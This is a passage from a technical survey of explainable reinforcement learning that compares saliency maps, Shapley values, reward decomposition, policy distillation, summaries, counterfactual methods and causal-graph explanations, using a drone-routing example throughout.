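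Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. They tested only two games and one training algorithm, so their results don't show that every such explanation is false, nor do they invalidate the hint-pixel experiment. A map can show that an agent's output is sensitive to some region, but learning what role the region plays requires changing the situation and observing what the agent does.

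Saliency maps may not help people predict behaviour either. In an experiment in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), maps that highlighted whole objects were no more helpful to people than plain screenshots for predicting a Pac-Man agent's moves. Recent work uses saliency more cautiously. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as something to measure across agents, and found only two earlier studies that had analysed the maps systematically. One of them found that agents' maps in Atari games became more similar to human gaze patterns during training.

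### Sharing the credit among inputs

The drone's two zeros come from changing one input while leaving the other in place. Shapley values avoid this by trying every combination. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose that the members join the group one at a time in a random order, and each gets the amount by which the total rises when she joins. Her Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

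$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the full set of members and $v(C)$ is what the group $C$ could win by itself. To explain an agent's action, we let the members be the features of the state and let $v(C)$ be the probability of the action when the agent knows only the features in $C$. Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The credits must add up to the total, features that always contribute equally must get equal credit, features that never contribute must get none, and credits must combine in proportion when we mix two policies.

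For the drone, suppose that an unknown input counts as 0, meaning no storm or a charged battery. Then $v(\emptyset)=0$, and $v$ is 1 as soon as we include either the storm or the low battery. If the storm joins first, it raises $v$ from 0 to 1. If it joins second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_S = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and the battery's is the same.

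The operator now knows that both inputs matter to the policy, which she couldn't learn from the two zeros. But if the drone's rule had required both a storm and a low battery, the storm would add nothing by joining first and 1 by joining second, so its value would again be one half. She therefore can't tell from the halves whether charging the battery would have changed the route. Changing one input at a time distinguishes the two rules, because it gives 1 for each input under the stricter rule. She would learn more from the two methods together than from either alone. The storm's responsibility score is also one half, but it would be 1 under the stricter rule.

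Another difficulty is what it means for an input to be "unknown". Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, replace the all-zero baseline with an average over the states that the agent visits:

$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s'),$$

where $s_C$ stands for the features in $C$ and $p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability of being in state $s'$ given those features. Suppose storms affect 20% of the drone's flights and low batteries affect 10%, independently. The drone then takes the longer route on 28% of its flights, so $v(\emptyset)=0.28$, and each input's credit falls from 0.5 to 0.36. Neither the drone nor today's flight has changed. The credits now explain why the drone was more likely to take the longer route today than on an average flight.

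This kind of average can also give credit to an input that the agent doesn't use. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances. The sign at the first junction has a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second has a left arrow and 2 miles. Someone who knew only the distance could still predict each turn perfectly, so the arrow and the distance each get a credit of 0.25 for the right turn. If we instead fill in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets zero. But then we have to run the policy on combinations that never occur, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach for this reason, and they warn that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms". Someone looking for causes would have reason to prefer the second,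 because it changes an input and leaves the others alone, as an intervention does.

The explanation also depends on which quantity is divided among the inputs. Several researchers had applied Shapley values to an agent's value function, but Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that the result explains neither what the agent does nor how well it performs. In their example, an agent playing noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent has to block a line. Every such game ends in a draw, so the value function is always zero and every square gets zero credit, including the two that make the block necessary. They propose instead dividing the return the agent would get if it had to choose its move without seeing some of the squares. The opponent's two marks then get the most credit. At the vehicle's first junction, left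 and right lead to equally short routes, so the sign gets credit for the turn but none for the length of the trip.

Explaining an action this way requires being able to run the policy and having a sample of the states it visits. Explaining outcomes also requires a simulator, or enough recorded experience to estimate what would happen if the agent acted differently. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values instead. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error against the exact values was below 0.01. Their largest version has 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training still converged in about as many steps as in smaller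 versions, but nobody can compute the exact values to check the result. They have not tested whether the values help people understand an agent, which they call a critical next step.

### What the agent stood to gain

The methods so far look for what in the situation led to an action. Reward decomposition concerns what the agent expected to follow from it. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful types, so that $R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$, and train the agent to estimate a separate $Q_c$ for each type. The agent still picks the action with the highest total. After each step, it finds the best next action overall and moves every estimate towards the reward it got plus the discounted value of that action:

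$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+})\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. All the types have to use the same $a^{+}$. An earlier method let each type assume its own favourite next action. In a small grid world, an agent trained that way stood below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and one of its estimates assumed that it could still go and collect some gold first. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that their version converges to the correct values when the agent stores its estimates in a table.

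To explain why the agent preferred action $a_1$ to $a_2$, they subtract one action's estimates from the other's. Suppose the drone's estimates for today's flight were as follows.

| Type of reward | Longer route | Short route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Storm damage | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Running out of charge | −1 | −8 | +7 |
| Total | −6 | −15 | +9 |

These numbers fit the drone's rule. The longer route still scores higher if we remove either the storm or the low battery, along with its penalties, but not if we remove both.

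With many types of reward, the list becomes too long to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and just enough disadvantages to show that every advantage in the set is needed. Here the disadvantages come to 3, so either +5 or +7 would be enough. The rule for ties selects the larger, and the operator learns that the drone took the longer route because the risk of running out of charge outweighed the lost time. The explanation omits the storm, which would also have been enough by itself, so she would be wrong to conclude that the battery was the only cause.

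This answers a contrastive question about consequences well. It's also faithful in one important respect, because the agent chooses its action by adding up these same numbers. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised that their agents chose actions almost entirely by "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide training. The crash penalty had hardly any influence, even close to the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most.

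But the table doesn't connect the expected storm damage to the weather report or to any other input. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, try to make such connections with a causal variant. Their method learns which parts of the state are enough to account for each type of reward, and favours parts that are few and distinct from one another. For the drone, it might link storm damage to the weather report. This link would be type-level, between a kind of input and a kind of reward, so the operator would still not know which of today's two conditions caused the choice.

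The method's main requirement is a reward that someone can split into meaningful parts, which an operator with only the finished network will usually lack. *TalkToAgent* (2025) reduces the work by giving a language model the reward function's code and asking it to write a decomposed version. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also divides each part by time step, so that a user can see when the agent expects each kind of reward. *Strategy Masking* (2025) lets users change a component's weight after training to change the agent's behaviour, which would also directly test whether that component mattered. Terzolo and Sinha (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, split the reward of language-model agents by subtask and tested this on four benchmarks, including web-style research tasks. They did this to improve training, but the same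 split could also be used for explanation.

### A readable copy of the policy

What the operator lacks most is the drone's rule. Distillation tries to recover it by training a simple model to imitate the network, most often a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced the best-known algorithm, VIPER. It repeats four steps:

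1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the network instead.
2. Look up what the network would do in each of these states, and add the answers to a growing dataset.
3. Draw a sample from the dataset in which each state $s$ has the weight $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, using the network's own value estimates.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. The first step is needed because an imperfect tree will reach states that the network would never visit, and it has to learn what to do in them. The weights in the third step make the tree more accurate in states where a bad action would lose the most reward. VIPER therefore needs a simulator, the network and the network's $Q$ values, though for a policy without $Q$ values it can use the logarithm of each action's probability.

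On the drone, VIPER could produce a tree that first tests whether there is a storm. If there is, the drone takes the longer route. If there isn't, the tree tests whether the battery is low, and the drone takes the longer route if it is. This is exactly the rule $D = S \lor B$, so the operator could see that either condition is enough. But the tree could mislead her about today's flight, because its path through the tree contains only the storm, even though the battery is also low. An equally accurate tree could test the battery first, and then today's path would contain only the battery. The order of the tests is a feature of the tree, and the network may process its inputs in a completely different way.

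Real policies also need much larger trees. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) trained a tree for each agent on 100,000 examples. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes with a maximum depth of 15, and about 4,200 with a maximum depth of 20. A computer can check properties of such a tree, and a person can trace one decision through it, but nobody can hold the whole policy in mind. VIPER's trees have the same problem, according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They are smaller than those of the imitation method VIPER builds on, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that they don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) therefore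 cuts branches off a distilled tree step by step and measures the reward after each cut, so users can see how much performance they give up for a shorter explanation.

Researchers usually measure a copy's quality by its fidelity, the share of test states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the tree uses the same inputs as the network. A tree that used only the distances on the road signs would match the vehicle at both junctions, but would stop matching it if somebody repainted a distance. The same caution applies to *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), in which a language model writes explanations based on a distilled tree. A mistake could enter when the tree copies the network or when the language model describes the tree.

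### Choosing which moments to show

A policy summary is a short collection of clips that is meant to give a person an idea of how an agent behaves in general. The standard algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, selects moments when the choice of action matters most. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes it, the importance of a state is

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The algorithm records the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of clips. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the collection, the algorithm replaces that state's clip with one showing the new state and the moments just before and after it. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares each new state with the most similar one in the collection, so that the clips don't all show the same kind of event. Both variants need $Q$ values and a supply of episodes. For an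 agent that always takes the action with the highest $Q$, a state's importance equals its weight in VIPER.

With the estimates in the table above, the importance of today's choice is 9. It would be 4 on a day with only a low battery, 3 on a clear day with a full battery, and 2 on a day with only a storm. A summary with room for one clip would show a flight like today's, with both a storm and a low battery. The operator would see the drone take the longer route but couldn't tell whether either condition alone would have led it to do so. The storm-only flight would help her most, but the algorithm would choose it last, because importance measures what is at stake for the agent, which can differ from what a person needs to see.

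User studies of summaries have had mixed results. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested HIGHLIGHTS and reward decomposition with people who watched agents in two environments. Reward decomposition improved their understanding in both, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man. One reason for using reward decomposition was an earlier study's finding that saliency maps added little to summaries.

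For teams of agents, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new kind of summary with a baseline that showed each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side. Twenty people used both, and they answered questions about the agents' coordination more accurately with the new summary. The baseline can mislead because the most likely sequences for individual agents may not combine into what the team is most likely to do. The participants were few and had an average age of 22.5, so the result may not extend to professional operators.

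*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) studied a question closer to the operator's. Its simulated drivers behaved normally until a trigger event, such as being in a certain lane above another car, and then switched to a different policy. Under one of these policies, the driver tried to hit other cars. Participants had to work out what the trigger was. Some watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, while others used a tool called ASQ-IT to search for clips that matched a description they gave. The paper reports that ASQ-IT helped people identify faulty behaviour. They could use it to look for situations that would distinguish one possible trigger from another, provided the agent had already been in those situations.

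## Explanations from changed situations and re-run episodes

If the drone has never flown in clear weather with a full battery, ASQ-IT cannot find a clip of such a flight, but the operator can still give the network those inputs and see which route it picks. Several methods build on this idea, some by changing the agent's situation and others by re-running a whole episode with different actions.

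### The smallest change that alters the choice

Counterfactual explanations first became popular for classifiers, such as a program that accepts or rejects loan applications. A rejected applicant wants to know what would have had to be different. In the method that Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, which Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, review along with its successors, we look for the input $x'$ that minimises

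$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $x$ is the actual application, $f$ is the classifier, $y'$ is the result the applicant wanted and $d$ measures distance. The first term penalises missing that result, the second penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

For an agent, we can replace the application with a state and the result with a different action. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, did this for Atari games. Searching over pixels works badly, because a change too small to see can be enough to change a network's action. They searched a compressed version of the network's internal representation instead:

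$$\min_{z}\ \lVert z - E_w(A(s)) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{a}\ \pi(D_w(z), a) = a'.$$

Here $A(s)$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer for the state $s$, $E_w$ compresses it, $D_w$ expands it, and $\pi$ turns it into action probabilities. In practice, a penalty replaces the constraint. Another network then generates a game frame to match the solution. In a Space Invaders example, the new frame lacks one of the enemies, and the agent moves right instead of moving left and shooting.

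The constraint applies to the internal point $z$, not to the finished picture, so confirming that the agent would act differently requires running it on the picture too. Some pictures also show impossible situations, such as two submarines in Seaquest, a game that only ever has one. Thirty people rated frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), giving the generated frames an average of 4.00 and real frames 4.97.

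Olson and colleagues also tested whether counterfactual frames help people find a fault. They trained one agent that couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well as a normal one. After watching videos of both, 17 of 30 people picked out the faulty agent. After studying counterfactual frames, 27 did, and 60% could say what it couldn't see, which none of them could before. A second group of 30 was shown real frames instead, each the closest match to the original among 25 million in which the agent had chosen another action. In that group, the number who picked out the faulty agent fell from 19 to 14, probably because even the closest match often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways. This fault was easy for the method to reveal, because the ship never moved in the frames generated for the faulty agent. The experiment didn't test whether people could work out why an agent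 without such a fault had made a particular choice.

### What the nearest change leaves open

For the drone, we look for the smallest change to the weather and the battery that makes it take the short route. The answer changes both inputs. If there had been no storm and the battery had been full, the drone would have taken the short route. This gives the operator one change that would have been enough to alter the action, but she can't learn anything from it about either input alone. The same statement would be true of drones with quite different rules.

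| The drone takes the longer route if there is | Route with no storm and a full battery | Cause of today's choice (2015 version) |
|---|---|---|
| a storm or a low battery | Short | The storm and the low battery as a pair |
| a storm and a low battery | Short | The storm, and also the low battery, each by itself |
| a storm | Short | The storm |
| a low battery | Short | The low battery |

The operator could rule out the last three rows if she knew that no smaller change would have worked. To show this, the search would have to be exhaustive and measure distance by the number of inputs changed. The pair it found would then be the cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, in a model containing only the two inputs and the action.

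Most methods measure distance in other ways. A drone might take the longer route when its wind reading and its load, each on a scale from 0 to 10, add up to more than 10. If both are 7, the nearest change in straight-line distance lowers both to 5, but lowering either one to 3 would also be enough. Each value therefore passes the but-for test by itself, although the nearest counterfactual changes both. When distance is measured inside a neural network, as in Olson and colleagues' method, it's even harder to know how many features of the situation a short step will change.

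Even a perfect search over inputs can miss a cause. Suppose the drone's network responds to the battery only when there is no storm. As we saw earlier, the storm alone was then the actual cause of today's choice. The nearest change that alters the choice still involves changing both the storm and the battery, because the search changes only inputs, and showing that the storm alone was the cause requires holding a variable inside the network at its actual value.

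Gajcin and Dusparic list counterfactual explanations among the answers to the question "Was it X that caused Y?" This is correct when the explanation changes only one input, because that input then passes the but-for test. When it changes several inputs together, someone still has to test smaller sets of those changes.

### Even if

A semifactual describes a change that would have made no difference, such as "Even if the battery had been full, the drone would have taken the longer route." The operator was missing this information. If she also learns that the drone would have taken the longer route even without the storm, she can combine the two statements with the counterfactual to work out the whole rule.

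Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024), in *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, developed the first method for finding semifactuals for learned agents. To explain an action in state $s$, they look for another state $s'$ in which the policy chooses the same action, $\pi(s') = \pi(s)$. There may be infinitely many, so they also score the sequence of actions $A$ that connects the two states:

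- Temporal distance is the number of actions in $A$. A farmer learns little from hearing that more water ten years ago wouldn't have raised this year's yield.
- Fidelity is $1 - \prod_{a \in A} \mathrm{softmax}(Q(s,\cdot))[a]$, which is small if the policy itself would be likely to take those actions.
- Stochastic uncertainty is the probability, over everything random in the environment, that the policy's choice would stay the same. They prefer paths on which it could easily have changed, because "even if your income were twice as high" is a stronger argument than "even if it were lower".
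- Exceptionality favours paths on which something unlikely happens, such as a drought.

The search can go backward, by changing the recent past, or forward, by continuing from the present. A backward semifactual might be that more rain last month would have left the fruit no heavier, and a forward one might be that more watering from now on won't help. Only backward semifactuals can be relevant to what caused a choice, because everything in a forward one happens after the choice.

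Semifactuals can also mislead. Gajcin and colleagues cite psychological research in which semifactuals made an outcome seem inevitable. If the operator hears only that the drone would have taken the longer route even without the storm, she may wrongly conclude that the storm was not part of the cause. In a user study in Gajcin (2025), *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, people rated semifactuals highly, but semifactuals had no significant effect on their understanding of the agent compared with a baseline method.

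### Goals, plans and time

Gajcin and Dusparic argue that researchers can't apply the definition of a counterfactual explanation used for classifiers to agents unchanged. A classifier handles each input independently, whereas an agent's states follow from one another and a single action is often a small part of a plan. A passenger in a self-driving car is more likely to ask why it took a certain road than why it turned its wheel by two degrees.

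They therefore broaden both what a counterfactual can explain and what it can change. It can explain an action, a plan or a whole policy. It can change the agent's goal, its preference between objectives such as speed and safety, an unexpected event or a social expectation, as well as a feature of the state. For example, a passenger may suspect that her driverless taxi is lost when it takes a long route. It would help her to know that the taxi would have taken the shorter road if its current goal had been to deliver her rather than to pick up somebody else. No change to the positions of nearby cars would explain the longer route.

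Time also affects which situations count as close. Giving a drone in mid-air a full battery changes only one number, but the real drone could reach that state only by landing and charging. Gajcin and Dusparic want a measure of distance that includes such steps. Such a measure matters if the explanation is meant as advice, or is meant to show people situations they will actually meet. It matters less for finding the cause of an action, because setting one input directly is a legitimate test even if the resulting situation could never occur.

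Counterfactuals about goals are harder to test. If the taxi's network receives its current goal as an input, we can change the goal and run the network again. If the goal exists only in the rewards used for training, we have to train a second agent with different rewards, and we are then comparing two agents rather than explaining the original.

Gajcin acted on part of this argument with the RACCER algorithm. It looks for counterfactual states that the agent could reach in a few likely steps and in which it would reliably choose the other action. In a user study, RACCER's explanations helped people understand an agent better than a baseline method's explanations did. In a simulation of a real bike-sharing system, it produced more realistic explanations than the baselines but struggled with the large number of possible actions.

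### Replaying an episode with different actions

When a drone delivers a parcel two hours late, the operator may want to know which of the drone's actions would have had to be different for it to arrive on time. Saulières counts six works that answer such questions by comparing what the agent did with an alternative sequence of actions.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best outcome that was available with at most $k$ changes. If $\tau$ is the recorded episode, with actions $a_t$, they solve

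$$\max_{\pi}\ \bar{o}_{\pi}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[a_t \neq a'_t] \le k,$$

where $\bar{o}_{\pi}(\tau)$ is the average total reward in the replayed episode and $a'_t$ are its actions. Their algorithm works backward from the last step. For every state and every number of changes still available, it compares keeping the recorded action with using up one change on the best alternative. This is guaranteed to find the optimum. They tried it on synthetic data and on records of cognitive behavioural therapy.

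The replay has to keep the original episode's luck. If a gust of wind delayed the drone, the same gust should blow in the replay. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore build a structural causal model of the environment, infer from what happened what its random terms could have been, and reuse them. But different models can fit the same data. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients, and a patient who got the first wasn't cured. If one coin toss settles the result whichever treatment she gets, the second wouldn't have cured her either. If each treatment has its own coin toss, the second would have had a 50% chance of curing her. No experiment can distinguish these models, because nobody can give the same patient both treatments at once.

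Tsirtsis and colleagues settle the matter by assumption. In their model, known as Gumbel-Max, each possible next state $s$ gets the score $\log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + U_{t,s}$, where $U_{t,s}$ is a random draw, and the state with the highest score occurs. A different action would therefore have changed the next state only if it made the observed state less likely relative to some alternative. For the patient, this implies that the second treatment would have failed too. The convention is reasonable, but any explanation built on it is no more reliable than the convention itself.

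Their method needs a short list of possible states and actions. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023) removes the limit on states. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, deal with actions that vary continuously, such as insulin doses. Counting changed actions makes little sense there, so they minimise the total relative change:

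$$\min_{\tau'}\ \sum_{t} \frac{|a'_t - a_t|}{\delta + |a_t|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\tau') > G(\tau),$$

where $G$ is the total reward and the small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. To solve this approximately, they train a new policy that earns the usual reward minus a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. In one simulated hour of a diabetes patient's treatment, slightly different doses raised the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7. Users can also fix the doses in certain states, for instance to follow a doctor's prescription.

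In Lunar Lander, Dong and colleagues' method found a better sequence of actions for 81% of the recorded segments, but the test set contained only 12 segments. Running the original policy again gave a better result for 61%, so a higher reward on a second run is weak evidence that the mistake in the first has been found. The method also uses no causal model, and its replays draw new random events. It therefore finds actions that tend to go better from the same starting point, which isn't quite the same as finding what would have gone better in the original episode.

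All these searches change only the agent's actions. If the parcel was late because the landing pad was blocked, the search may still report that the drone should have flown faster, because it can't test what would have happened with the pad clear.

### Nudging the actions and watching the reward

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ask why a policy succeeds or fails in general. They run it many times and intervene on each action by adding a small random shift, so that the environment receives $A_t + \delta A_t$ with $\delta A_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t)$. They then summarise every state and action, thousands of details in all, in a single variable $Z$ that accounts for as much of the variation in total reward $Y$ as possible.

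A good summary has to respond to interventions as the full system does. This requirement is called interventional consistency. Let $\tau$ be the function that turns a detailed episode into the summary, and $\omega$ the function that turns a shift in the actions into a shift in the summary. For every shift $i$, we want

$$\tau_{\#}\!\left[P_{\mathcal{L}}^{(i)}\right] = P_{\mathcal{H}}^{(\omega(i))}.$$

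We can shift the actions in the detailed system $\mathcal{L}$, let the episodes run and summarise them, or we can shift $Z$ directly in the small model $\mathcal{H}$. Both should give the same distribution of results. The two distributions usually can't be made exactly equal, so Kekić and colleagues minimise the average mismatch between them. They prove that, for a certain class of systems, if an exact summary exists, it is unique up to its scale and zero point. Without this uniqueness, two equally good summaries could give conflicting explanations.

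$Z$ is a sum of simple functions of each variable at each moment, which can be displayed as heat maps. The first task was to swing a pendulum upright. One policy did better when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left. The task is symmetrical and the starting positions were random, so the bias must have come from the policy. The maps for another policy indicated that it should apply more negative torque late in the episode. This policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then had to swing it through a full circle.

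The second task was table tennis with a simulated robot arm. Reward was high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when the arm swung forward too early. The robot also had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net, and the positions of 400 missed balls fit this pattern. These two findings about the ball's path come from natural differences between the balls. The random shifts can't be the evidence for them, because the robot's actions don't affect the ball before it arrives.

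These are type-level claims about what helps or harms a policy across many episodes. An engineer could use them to decide what to retrain, but not to explain why the robot missed one particular ball.

### A language model that questions a simulator

Most events have many causes, and people mention only a few. According to the counterfactual effect size model, a theory from cognitive science, people imagine many situations similar to the real one and pick the cause that correlates most strongly with the effect across them. If a drunk driver hits a tree, we blame the drinking, because the driver wouldn't have crashed sober but would have crashed even without that tree. The theory could help the drone's operator choose what to mention. Suppose she imagines storms on 20% of flights and low batteries on 10%, as in the earlier example. The correlation with the longer route is about 0.80 for storms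 and 0.53 for low batteries, so she would mention the storm.

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, base their system AXIS on this theory. AXIS doesn't calculate correlations. A language model decides which situations to try, and a simulator shows what would happen in them. When a user asks, say, why a car changed lanes, AXIS proceeds as follows:

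1. It gives the language model a written description of what each vehicle did.
2. The model picks one of four queries. It can add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently from a chosen moment, or ask what one was doing at some moment.
3. The simulator runs the changed scene, and AXIS turns the results and the car's rewards into text.
4. The model writes a provisional explanation, then either asks another query or stops. After at most ten rounds, it writes a final explanation based on everything so far.

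In one test scene, a car changed lanes because another vehicle cut in front of it and slowed down to turn. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly answered that the other vehicle had moved ahead and created space, but with AXIS it correctly answered that the car was avoiding that vehicle.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenes with up to five vehicles. Another model, Claude 3.5, judged each explanation by comparing it with an expert's, rating how satisfying it was, and using it to predict the car's goal and next action. Each cell below gives the result without AXIS, then with it.

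| Model | Correctness (1–5) | Preference (1–5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

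Correctness rose for every model, though some of the gains are no larger than the standard errors of about 0.3. The comparison also favours AXIS because its figures come from the round that scored best on correctness and preference, while the models without it had one attempt. No people took part, and the judge sometimes marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, which human readers may not want. With no explanation at all, the judge predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time.

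AXIS did worst when the cause was something the language models didn't test. In two scenes another driver behaved irrationally, and the models never tested this. In three others a vehicle was hidden from view. In one of these, a car stopped because another car with priority had stopped, which suggested that something was coming from behind a building. The models either missed these hidden causes or treated every other vehicle as hidden.

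Another limitation is that each query changes only one vehicle. In Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper, DeepSeek-R1 explains that the car changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid the other vehicle, because the car stayed in its lane when that vehicle was absent or didn't cut in. This but-for test works here because there was no backup cause. But if two vehicles had blocked the lane and either would have been enough to make the car move over, removing them one at a time would have made both look irrelevant, like the drone's storm and low battery.

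## Causal explanations from a graph of the domain

Several methods start from a causal graph of the domain, which an expert can write down without a simulator. For a drone, the graph might record that storms damage parcels and that long flights drain the battery. The best known of these methods is the action influence model, from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* by Madumal, Miller and colleagues. The paper's main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II.

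### A graph with actions on its arrows

The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers or attack. An expert describes the game with nine variables, such as the numbers of workers ($W$), supply depots ($S$), barracks ($B$) and allied units ($A_n$), and draws an arrow wherever one variable affects another. Each arrow is labelled with an action and applies only when the agent takes that action. For example, the number of workers affects the number of depots only when the agent builds a depot, and the numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of allied units only when the agent trains soldiers. The arrows for attacking end at the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed ($D_u$ and $D_b$), which stand for the agent's rewards.

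An ordinary structural causal model has one equation for each variable. An action influence model has one for each variable and each action that affects it, for example

$$A_n = F_{A_n,\,\text{train}}(S, B)$$

for the size of the army when the agent trains soldiers. The expert doesn't have to write these equations. During the agent's training, the method stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws records at random and uses each one to adjust only the equations for the action in that record. A record of building a depot adjusts only the equation that predicts depots from workers. Madumal and colleagues tried three kinds of regression and found that linear regression was usually good enough. They argue that a person can easily write down which way the arrows point, and can check this against data, whereas learning a full model of the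 game would be difficult.

### Reading an explanation off the graph

To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the method follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. Depots allow a larger army, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings. On a large graph the full chain would be too long to read, so Madumal and colleagues define a "minimally complete explanation" that contains only the variable the action changes directly, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards. They keep the end of the chain because psychologists have found that people explain actions mainly by goals, and the rewards are the closest thing this agent has to goals. The chain in the depot example is so short that this leaves nothing out.

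To explain why the agent built a depot instead of barracks, the method compares two chains. The first has the values from the actual game, with 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks, 22 allied units, 10 destroyed enemy units and 7 destroyed buildings. The second has the values from an imagined state in which barracks would have been the right choice, and it differs only in having 3 depots. The method keeps only this difference, and a template turns it into the explanation that building a depot was more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

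It isn't entirely clear where the 3 comes from. According to the definition, the method should keep the current values of whatever comes before the alternative action and use the equations to calculate what comes after it. But in the graph, building barracks doesn't affect the number of depots. Madumal and colleagues describe 3 as the optimal number of depots at that moment, and the imagined state as the best conditions for choosing barracks. This could be checked by giving the network a state with 3 depots and seeing whether it builds barracks, but the method doesn't run the policy at all when it generates an explanation.

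### No test for a cause

Madumal and colleagues take their definition of a structural causal model from Halpern and Pearl. They also shorten Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause to one sentence, which says that some variables and their values cause an event if there is a counterfactual context in which those variables are different and the event doesn't happen. This version leaves out the limits on contingencies and the requirement that a cause be minimal. Taken literally, it would make almost anything a cause. If the drone took the longer route today with a red parcel, but would have taken the short route on some clear day with a blue parcel and a full battery, the red parcel would count as a cause of today's route.

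The loose wording does not affect the explanations, because none of the definitions that produce them uses actual causation. Every step follows arrows or compares values. An arrow shows only that one variable can affect another in some circumstances. For example, there is an arrow from Billy's choice to the window even though Suzy broke it.

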